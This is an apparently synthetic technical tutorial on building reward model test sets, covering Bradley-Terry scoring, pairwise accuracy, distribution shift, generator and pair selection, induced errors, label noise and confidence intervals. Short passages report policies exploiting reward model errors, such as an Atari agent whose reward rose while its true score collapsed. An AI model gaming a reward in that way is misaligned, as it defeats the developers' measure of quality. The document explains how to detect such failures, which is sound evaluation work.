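# Building reward model test sets from newly generated responses and new gold labels

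## What a reward model test measures and why it needs new responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments, which are impractical to collect for every response in a training run. This only works if the scores agree with the judgments they replace. A reward model test checks that agreement on a sample of responses by comparing the scores with gold labels, the judgments that the testers treat as true.

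A reward model's test results depend on where the test responses come from. The model can do well on responses like those in its training data and still do badly in use, because developers apply it to the output of a different language model, which keeps changing during training.

### From pairs of responses to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. In the usual construction, which Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, set out, the language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and one added linear layer maps that vector to a score. The training data consist of pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater preferred. To get from scores to preferences, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If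 $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\ln P$ over the pairs, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. The value of $-\ln P$ is 0.31 for a pair in which the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 for a pair in which it trails by one point.

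*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training objective does not require absolute scores. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Training also never compares the scores of responses to two different prompts.

The main use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described the general scheme: learn from the user's feedback what to achieve, then use reinforcement learning to find out how. With language models, the model in training, known as the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$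 that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Best-of-N is the simpler use and doesn't change the policy. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one.

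Best-of-N and RLHF both select for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. If a reward model overrates some kind of response, best-of-N will tend to pick that kind whenever it appears among the N, and RLHF will make it appear more often. An error that has little effect on an average response can therefore have a large effect after selection.

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the gold-preferred response the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it for a set $S$ of pairs, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, as

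$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a success.

Suppose a reward model scores three pairs of responses. In the first pair, the preferred response scores 2.1 and the other 0.4. In the second, the preferred response scores 1.0 and the other 0.9, and in the third, −0.3 and 1.5. The reward model orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. The near-tie in the second pair counts as much as the clear win in the first. In the third pair, the reward model scores the worse response 1.8 points higher, but this counts the same as a much smaller error, even though training would reinforce a large error in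 that direction.

### What a held-out slice leaves unchanged

The easiest way to get test pairs is to set aside part of the preference dataset before training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, trains reward models to judge how language model agents handle private information and tests them on 200 comparisons from its own held-out split. The untrained base models scored between 0.43 and 0.52, and the best trained reward model scored 0.830. Using an untrained base model directly as the source of reward made the policy worse than it had been at the start, so a poor result on held-out data is a good reason to reject a reward model.

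A good result is much weaker evidence. The prompts in the slice are new to the reward model, but the responses come from the same language models, or generators, that wrote the training responses. Each generator tends toward a certain length, layout and phrasing. A reward model can learn which of these features were more common in the winning responses of the training pairs, and the same features will be more common in the winning responses of the slice, whether or not they relate to quality.

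The labels in a held-out set also come from the same raters as the training labels, so they carry the same biases. Suppose the raters favor whichever answer sounds more confident. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through the effects of a systematic shift of this kind. Bradley-Terry training can absorb the shift into the score differences, and if the difference between two responses changes by $\Delta r$, the odds between them under the ideal policy change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 0.2 multiplies the odds by more than seven, though the paper notes that actual training will depart from this ideal. A reward model that has absorbed the bias scores better on the held-out labels because of it, and a larger held-out set would not fix this.

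*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark with quite different prompts or responses may be misleading. Training also changes the policy, while the reward model usually stays fixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) says this growing mismatch makes the reward model's errors worse as training proceeds.

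### Prompt shift and response shift

The data a reward model meets later can differ from its training data in its prompts or its responses. Under prompt shift, people ask about different things, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to judge summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts are similar but the responses come from a different source, typically a generator that contributed nothing to the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinction in these terms.

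Hong and colleagues built four test sets: one with the training prompts and the original response generators, one with only new prompts, one with only new generators, and one with both new. They started from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with responses from 17 language models, and sampled further responses from four other models, including Gemma-2-2B-It and Olmo2-7B-Instruct. They call it over-optimisation when accuracy rises on the set that changes neither prompts nor generators but stalls or falls on the other three. An ordinary held-out slice corresponds to the set with new prompts and old generators, so accuracy on it can stay high while the reward model gets worse on responses from other models. The gold labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, instead of people, which keeps the design clean and cheap but means that the test sets measure agreement with ArmoRM.

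*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures how far the data under the policy have moved from the reward model's training data, and splits that distance into a prompt shift and a response shift. Only the response shift depends on the policy's parameters, so it changes with every update. A developer who picks the prompts in advance can measure the prompt shift before policy training begins.

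### How much accuracy each shift costs

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made the first controlled comparison in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using one reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of English summaries with human preferences. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the reward model's confidence, computed with the Bradley-Terry formula, and its actual accuracy.

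| Prompts | Responses | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by two points on shifted prompts and by six to seven points on shifted responses. Confidence did not fall correspondingly, so the scores were little help in detecting the drop. This result comes from one reward model, and a translated summary differs from one written by an unfamiliar generator. Bad translation may also have changed which of two summaries was better. In another of their experiments, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and they concede that at high rates of damage it is unclear whether the original preference still holds. Anyone who alters a response and keeps its old label risks the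 label no longer being correct.

Lin and colleagues avoided it in a 2024 experiment that is closer to a test with new responses, though its models are also dated now. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy trained this way still defines an implicit reward model, whose score is $\beta \ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and they compared it with an ordinary explicit reward model. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts, sampled new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 label the new pairs by the dataset's original procedure. To test prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same labellers had judged. The explicit reward model did better under both shifts.

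In a broader experiment in the same study, Lin and colleagues trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. Explicit reward models lost between 3.4 and 14.2 points of accuracy, depending on the base model and the training set, and implicit ones lost between 7.5 and 18.5. (The abstract's figures of 3% on average and 7% at most are for how far the implicit models trailed the explicit ones.) These losses can't be attributed to new responses alone, because the other datasets also had different prompts and different raters, human in some cases and GPT-4 in others. Part of the loss may be disagreement between raters.

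The follow-up by Razin and colleagues shows that which of two types of reward model is more accurate can depend on how the test data differ from the training data. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, from six base models of one to eight billion parameters. On UltraFeedback's own test set, the explicit models averaged 75.2% accuracy and the implicit ones 64.6%. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, the averages fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, averaging 72.0% against 62.1% for the explicit ones. Someone who used the UltraFeedback test set to choose between the two types for a mathematics run would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

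In a smaller experiment in that study, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to favour agreement. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on the original responses, with both the training prompts and new ones. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit models dropped to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models ranked almost all the paraphrased pairs the wrong way round. A test that kept the original responses would not have revealed this, however many new prompts it used.

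Response shift does not always do damage. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in which the researchers checked all 25,600 of the policy's samples per run against an answer key. With the paper's proposed reward, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy was not finding answers that the reward overrated, though 100 steps is a short run. Showing this required labels on the policy's own answers as they changed, which a fixed benchmark does not provide. However, Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, still struggle with unfamiliar domains, difficulty levels and response formats.

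### New responses need new labels

Researchers wanted this kind of accuracy before chat models existed. Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model to be accurate "*off-policy*, on states the agent has never visited", so that the agent would explore good courses of action it had not yet tried and avoid bad ones without having to try them first. They also repeated a warning from Atari games, where a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more reward from it while its true game score collapsed.

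For a language model, an unvisited state is a response that the policy has not yet written. Such responses matter even though only the current policy's outputs count at any point in RLHF, because the policy changes and responses it never writes today may be common after another thousand updates. Samples from the current policy test the reward model on the kind of responses it scores now. Samples from unseen generators, whose responses were absent from the reward model's training data, give some idea of how it will do on other responses, though no finite set of generators can cover everything a policy might write. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark, partly meets this need by pairing mostly unseen human prompts with responses from models that were current at the time.

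Newly sampled responses have no gold labels, so testers get labels from three main sources. Paid annotators, who may be experts in the subject, compare the responses and record which is better. Arena votes come from public sites where users see two anonymous models' responses side by side and choose the one they prefer. Correctness checks use a program or an answer key to mark each response right or wrong, as unit tests do for code.

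## Choosing the generators and forming the pairs

Before labeling begins, the test's builders have to pick prompts, sample responses and decide which responses to compare. These choices limit which reward model errors the test can reveal. If no generator produces a certain kind of bad answer, the test can't show whether the reward model would score it too highly.

### Prompts

Labeling is inexpensive when the questions already have an answer key. For one part of their test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took up to 500 random prompts from each of five public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and instruction following. A script can mark every response, but these questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot, and they may have been in the generators' training data.

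*RewardBench 2* instead takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. Manual checks and filtering cut an initial set of around 3,000 prompts to 1,865. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also draws mainly on WildChat, and sorts the queries into 49 scenarios because people want different things from a summary and from a piece of creative writing. Prompts like these are closer to ordinary use, but the responses to them take more work to label.

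For a test of one particular training run, the natural choice is the run's own prompts.

### One generator or many

In a cross-model design, a pool of language models answers each prompt. Zhou and colleagues used 14 models, ranging from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, and gave priority to pairs whose responses came from different models. Frick and colleagues used 20 models for the human-preference part of their test. Cross-model pairs resemble the comparisons a developer makes when building a preference dataset from several models' output, or a user makes when choosing between chatbots. They are also a sensible choice when it is not yet known which policy the reward model will train. However, a reward model can get many of these pairs right just by favouring the stronger generator's style.

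The alternative is to draw many samples from one model. For the correctness part of their test, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from one generator at a time, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. This imitates best-of-N, in which all the candidates come from one model, and reinforcement learning steps that compare several of the policy's responses to the same prompt. The generator's general style stays roughly constant, so it gives the reward model less help in telling the responses apart.

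Sampling from the current policy, the latest version of the model in training, also gives same-model pairs, but the builder has to sample again as the policy changes. This design comes closest to the responses the reward model scores during training, but it also goes out of date the fastest. Meta worked this way on Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, collecting human preferences in weekly batches.

*RewardBench 2* used factual questions to compare sets in which all four responses to a prompt came from one model with sets that mixed models. It found no clear difference in difficulty, although one would expect same-model pairs to be harder. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so the choice also did little to favour particular reward models. This is reassuring for anyone who already has a cross-model test of factual accuracy, but it may not carry over to general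 preferences, where style has more influence on which response people prefer.

For instructions such as "answer without the letter u", *RewardBench 2* takes all responses to a prompt from the same model. Otherwise a test could pair a good response that breaks the rule with a poor one that follows it, and it isn't obvious which a reward model should prefer. Using one generator keeps the general quality of the responses similar, so the label can depend only on whether a response follows the rule.

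### Who belongs in the pool

A strong model is not always a useful generator, because it may give too few bad responses. Most recent models correctly refuse harmful requests, so *RewardBench 2* needed a wide range of models for its safety questions, including one with deliberately weak safeguards. It used only five strong models for the precise instructions, because even they often fail at that task.

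The generator pool can also favour some reward models over others. *RewardBench 2* checked whether reward models prefer responses from the language model they were built on. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked responses from eight generators to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. All the groups ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this. Even though the effect was small, a test with a single Llama generator would be a poor way to compare a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one.

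Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's writing more than those trained on another dataset did. A builder who wants unseen generators therefore has to check which models wrote the reward model's training responses and leave those models out, preferably along with their close relatives.

### Temperature and number of samples

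Temperature controls how random a generator's choice of each word is. Near 0, the model gives almost the same response every time, while at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. A test meant to imitate a training run should use that run's temperature. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, sampled eight responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 during training but evaluated the finished policy at 0.6. A test sampled at 0.6 would probably have contained fewer of the unusual responses that the reward had to score during training.

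A high temperature doesn't guarantee varied answers. Frick and colleagues found that some models' answers to the programming questions were almost all identical. They changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied. They chose 32 samples because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. They also note that picking the best of 32 moves the output about as far from the original model as ordinary RLHF training does.

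Builders should also check how often answers hit the length limit. The policy trained in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* hit a limit of 3,072 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on 9.7% of its answers to a held-out mathematics test, compared with 4.3% before training. A truncated answer is marked wrong against an answer key if its final result is missing. Pairs with such answers are easy to judge because the wrong answer stops in the middle.

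### A filter that can use up the prompts

A prompt yields no right-wrong pair if all 32 responses are right or all are wrong. Frick and colleagues went further and kept only prompts that the generator answered correctly 10% to 90% of the time, with exceptions for benchmarks that had few usable prompts. They considered prompts above 90% too easy, and they worried that the few correct answers to prompts below 10% might be lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, with nonsensical reasoning behind them.

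This rule is expensive with a good generator. Ten percent of 32 is 3.2 and 90% is 28.8, so a prompt needs between 4 and 28 correct answers. If the generator is right 95% of the time on every prompt, almost all the failures of the rule come from having fewer than four wrong answers. With $W$ as the number of wrong answers,

$$P(W\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{32}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{32-k}\approx 1-0.926=0.074.$$

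About 7% of the prompts are usable. The same calculation for other generators shows how suddenly the supply runs out:

| Generator's accuracy on each prompt | Share of prompts usable | Usable out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 453 |
| 90% | 40% | 200 |
| 95% | 7% | 37 |
| 98% | 0.4% | 2 |

Frick and colleagues wanted 128 prompts per generator from each benchmark. For a generator with 95% accuracy, this would take about 1,730 prompts and 55,000 responses. Such accuracy is not unusual. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, solved 96% of the easiest problems in the mathematics test before *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained it.

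Prompts vary in difficulty, so a generator's average accuracy alone does not determine how many prompts pass the filter. A generator could reach 95% by solving 90% of the prompts every time and the other 10% half the time, in which case nearly all of that 10% would pass. It could also reach 95% by always solving 95% of the prompts and always failing the rest, in which case none would pass. Sampling a small batch first is useful for seeing how the successes are distributed across prompts.

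If a generator gets too many answers right, the builder can use harder prompts or a weaker generator. *RewardBench 2* used a weaker generator in an experiment on best-of-16 sampling, choosing an earlier training stage of an ordinary instruction-tuned model after that model and two others, all with seven or eight billion parameters, got too many answers right. Harder prompts seem preferable when they are available, because a weak generator makes mistakes that the policy may no longer make.

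The filter also removes prompts that the generator almost never answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. A test made of right-wrong pairs can't cover these problems, although a reward model may well give some of the failed attempts high scores. To check for such scores, a builder has to label responses individually and look at the score of each one.

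### From responses to pairs

A prompt with 28 right and 4 wrong answers gives 112 possible right-wrong pairs, and one with 16 of each gives 256. If the test included every pair, the evenly split prompt would count more than twice as much as the other. Frick and colleagues avoided this by drawing five pairs from each prompt.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every response on a five-point scale, then formed pairs only from responses whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. This excluded comparisons between an excellent response and a terrible one. They also balanced smaller and larger differences within that range.

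Some tests replace pairs with short lists. *RewardBench 2* mostly uses one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%, which leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. This format is also closer to best-of-N, where overrating a single response can lead the reward model to pick the wrong one.

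### Natural and induced errors

The wrong answers discussed so far are mostly natural errors, which a generator makes while trying to answer well. A builder who can't collect enough of them can induce errors instead. The usual methods are to add a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't see) telling the generator to get something wrong, to edit an error into a correct response, or to have the generator answer a slightly different question.

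Induced errors can be easier to detect than natural ones. A generator that makes mistakes on request can usually produce the right answer, and a reward model with similar knowledge will easily detect the mistake. A natural error is more likely to be one that both models treat as plausible. Editing a response can also leave a changed sentence that no longer fits the ones around it. If every wrong response comes from the same instruction or the same editing model, the wrong responses may share a length or tone that the correct ones lack, and the reward model can then pick the right response without detecting the error. Frick and colleagues avoid induced errors for this reason and collect what they call "unforced" ones.

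*RewardBench 2* compared natural and induced errors on its factual questions. The induced errors came from generators instructed, in a system prompt, to make subtle factual mistakes. The set was hardest for reward models when all the wrong responses were natural. But using only natural errors left fewer questions, so the final version combines 213 questions with natural errors and 269 with induced ones. One rejected answer in its published examples says Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus", which looks more like an induced error than a natural one.

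Its other subsets roughly fit this pattern, though they test different skills. The leading reward model scored 98.4% on the subset about staying on topic, where every wrong response answers an altered version of the question, and 77.6% on mathematics, where all the errors are natural.

Induced differences do not always make a test easy. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had seven language models write responses in assigned styles. Each style set a level from one to five for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two of the four styles used for a prompt had to differ by at least eight levels in total. Given all four responses, a language model then wrote a new prompt for each, so that only that response would fit. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response got a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one got a prompt about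 explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

Every response in this design is the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three. For any two responses A and B, A should win under A's prompt and B under B's prompt, so a reward model that ignores the prompt and always prefers A gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Its overall accuracy is 50%, even if it can recognize the generators or judge the general quality of their writing. In an ordinary cross-model test, a reward model could use those cues to score above 50% while ignoring the prompt.

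The best reward model that Zhou and Li tested chose the right response in 70% of pairs and ranked it first out of four about 49% of the time. The test is evidently hard, but it is also artificial, because people seldom describe the style they want so clearly, and a model wrote the description after reading the response that was supposed to match it.

### Measuring a reward on the policy in training

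The experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how a builder can use the current policy as the generator. The reward is the output of a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a mathematics problem and a response, then gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It never sees the answer key. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because such models tend to favour one position. They then correct the averaged probability $p$ with two fixed numbers, $a$ and $b$:

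$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad a=1.036,\quad b=-0.556.$$

This mostly makes the model less confident. For example, a raw probability of 80% becomes 71%. The researchers fitted the two numbers to 1,024 labelled answers from Frick and colleagues' published dataset. That dataset's four generators wrote the answers. The researchers then kept the numbers fixed and used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, which had written none of those answers.

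At each training step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems. The answer key's grades did not affect training (except in a separate comparison run that used them as the reward), so they could serve as gold labels. Because reinforcement learning produces the responses anyway, the test takes almost no extra work when an answer key exists.

The main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the responses into ten bins by their reward, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each bin $b$, one takes the difference between the average reward $\bar p_b$ and the share of correct answers $a_b$, and weights it by the number of responses $n_b$ in the bin:

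$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-a_b\big|.$$

Suppose a tenth of all responses fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with an average reward of 0.85, but only 78% of them are correct. The bin adds 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.78) = 0.007 to the error. A perfectly calibrated reward has an error of 0.

The reward had an error of 0.074 on the policy's own samples. A judge built on the same underlying language model, with the same question and calibration answers, had an error of 0.141. The judge's probability came directly from the model's prediction of the next word. Much of the reward's error is probably underestimation, since the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy.

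A well-calibrated reward can still rank responses poorly, and pairwise accuracy measures ranking. When exactly one of the eight responses to a problem was correct, which is the hardest case for same-model comparisons, the reward placed it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge and 12.5% for guessing. In 57% of the groups, the responses were all correct or all incorrect, so there were no correct-incorrect pairs to rank.

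Calibration also depended on the prompts. In another run, the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times out of eight. The error rose to 0.11, and the reward now overestimated the policy's accuracy instead of underestimating it. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The two correction numbers had been fitted on answers to problems of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set in which most answers were wrong. The researchers suggest refitting them on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but had not yet tried this.

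The results cover only mathematics and one small policy, with one random seed per run, and the reward model is a product of the researchers' own company. Other developers can more safely copy the method than rely on the numbers. The method depends on automatic marking, because paying people to judge 25,600 responses per run would be too expensive for a routine check.

Samples from the current policy are also of limited use outside their own training run. The same starting model would learn to write differently if trained against a different reward model, and the old samples would no longer come from the current policy. Anyone choosing between reward models before training starts still needs a fixed set of responses from other generators.

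## How label noise and sample size limit what a test can show

Gold labels are sometimes wrong, for example when a rater misreads a response or a unit test passes a broken program. It is less obvious what makes a preference label wrong. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines the correct label as the choice that most of the rater population would make. Under this definition, careful raters with minority tastes add noise, as careless raters do.

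### The noise formula

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of gold labels that are wrong. Assume for now that the errors are symmetric: a label is equally likely to be wrong whichever response is better and whichever one the reward model picks. The reward model then agrees with the label if both are right, which has probability $a(1-e)$, or if both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)e$. Its observed accuracy is

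$$A = a(1-e)+(1-a)e = e+(1-2e)\,a.$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. A perfect one scores 75%. This maximum is called the noise ceiling and equals $1-e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Guessing still scores 50%, so a perfect reward model scores only 25 points higher than guessing.

If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, an observed accuracy of $A$ implies a true accuracy of $a=(A-e)/(1-2e)$. An observed 65% means a true accuracy of 65% if no labels are wrong, 69% if 10% are, 80% if 25% are, and 100% if 35% are. The score means little without an estimate of $e$, which differs between paid annotators, arena votes and correctness checks.

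Symmetric noise doesn't change which of two reward models is expected to score higher, but it multiplies the expected gap between them by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a true lead of four points shrinks to two on average.

If a reward model scores above the ceiling, for example 80% on labels thought to be 25% wrong, then either the estimate of $e$ is too high or the model is reproducing the raters' mistakes.

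### When raters favour longer responses

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. For example, raters who like long responses might choose wrongly only 5% of the time when the longer response is better, but 45% of the time when the shorter one is better. If each case makes up half of the pairs, the overall error rate is again 25%. The table shows how these errors affect the results for three hypothetical reward models.

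| Reward model | Right when longer is better | Right when shorter is better | True accuracy | Observed accuracy | After correcting for 25% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to length | 82% | 82% | 82% | 66% | 82% |
| Leans toward length | 95% | 65% | 80% | 71% | 92% |
| Always picks the longer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The best reward model scores lowest, four points below a rule that ignores the content of the responses. The symmetric correction makes this worse by raising that rule's score from 70% to 90%. Any other feature that both the raters and a reward model overvalue, such as a confident tone or a bulleted layout, would have the same effect.

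A correction that allows for unequal error rates does exist. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. To use it here, take all the pairs in which a reward model picked the longer response. Let $\theta$ be the share in which the longer response really is better and $p$ the share in which the label says so. Let $q_1$ be the raters' accuracy when the longer response is better and $q_0$ their accuracy when the shorter one is. Then

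$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0),\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For the rule that always picks the longer response, $p$ = 0.70, $q_1$ = 0.95 and $q_0$ = 0.55, so $\theta$ = 0.25/0.50 = 50%, which is its true accuracy. For the other two reward models, the builder repeats the calculation on the pairs where each picked the shorter response and combines the results. If $q_0=q_1=1-e$, the formula reduces to the symmetric one.

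The builder has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of pairs with more trustworthy labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) substitutes such estimates into the formula and proposes a way to divide the calibration labels that narrows the confidence interval. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $q_0+q_1-1$ is small. If the raters in the example had recognized a better short response only 15% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1, and a one-point sampling error in $p$ would become a ten-point error in $\theta$.

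According to the same study, a calibration set can be reused for another model's answers only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. Raters who judge one generator's responses well may be misled by another's more persuasive style, so the builder of a test that keeps adding generators should recheck some labels for each new one.

The correction also covers only the feature the builder thought to examine. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles uneven error rates by dividing the outputs into groups and modelling the grader's errors separately in each. Someone still has to choose the groups, and smaller groups have fewer calibration labels.

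### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a different sample of pairs would give a somewhat different score. For $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of an observed accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on each side gives the usual 95% confidence interval. The human-preference test by Frick and colleagues has 16,038 pairs, so at 65% accuracy the standard error is about 0.4 points. The mathematics subset of RewardBench 2 has 183 questions. At 70%, its standard error is about 3.4 points, and the interval runs from roughly 63% to 77%. Two reward models five points apart on this subset may be equally good.

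Correcting for label noise also magnifies the sampling error, because it means dividing by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sampling error doubles, so an error of 0.4 points in the observed accuracy becomes about 0.8 points in the estimate of true accuracy.

The formula for the interval fails on very small subsets. If a reward model gets all 20 pairs in a category right, the standard error is zero, which would mean complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and found that such intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than they should. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, both of which are easy to compute with standard software. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to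 100%. With a few hundred pairs, the simple formula is usually good enough.

A more common mistake is to treat related pairs as independent. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt in the correctness part of their test, and a reward model that handles a prompt badly may get all five wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44.

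With 128 prompts, five pairs each and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.8 points if all 640 pairs are treated as independent. If results on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error is 2.7 points. With perfect correlation it is 4.1 points, the same as for 128 independent pairs.

### Comparing reward models on the same pairs

Some pairs are hard for every reward model. If two reward models are tested on different sets, one may get more of the hard pairs by chance. If they are tested on the same set, both get the same hard pairs, so this source of luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

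Suppose two reward models score 72% and 70% on 1,000 pairs. If each had its own 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, as large as the difference itself. Now suppose they took the same 1,000 and disagreed on only 100, with the better one right on 60 of these and the other on 40. The 900 pairs on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. With $d$ as the share of pairs on which they disagree and $\delta$ as the difference in accuracy,

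$$\mathrm{SE}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.0004}{1000}}\approx 1.0\text{ point}.$$

This halves the error without any extra labels. Separate sets would need four times as many pairs to reach the same error. Miller therefore advises analysing the differences question by question whenever two models answer the same questions.

He also gives a formula for the number of independent pairs a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about $7.85\,(d-\delta^2)/\delta^2$ pairs. For a two-point difference and 10% disagreement, this is about 1,950. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the observed difference shrinks to one point, while disagreement stays at 10% because it does not depend on the labels. The test then needs about 7,840 pairs.

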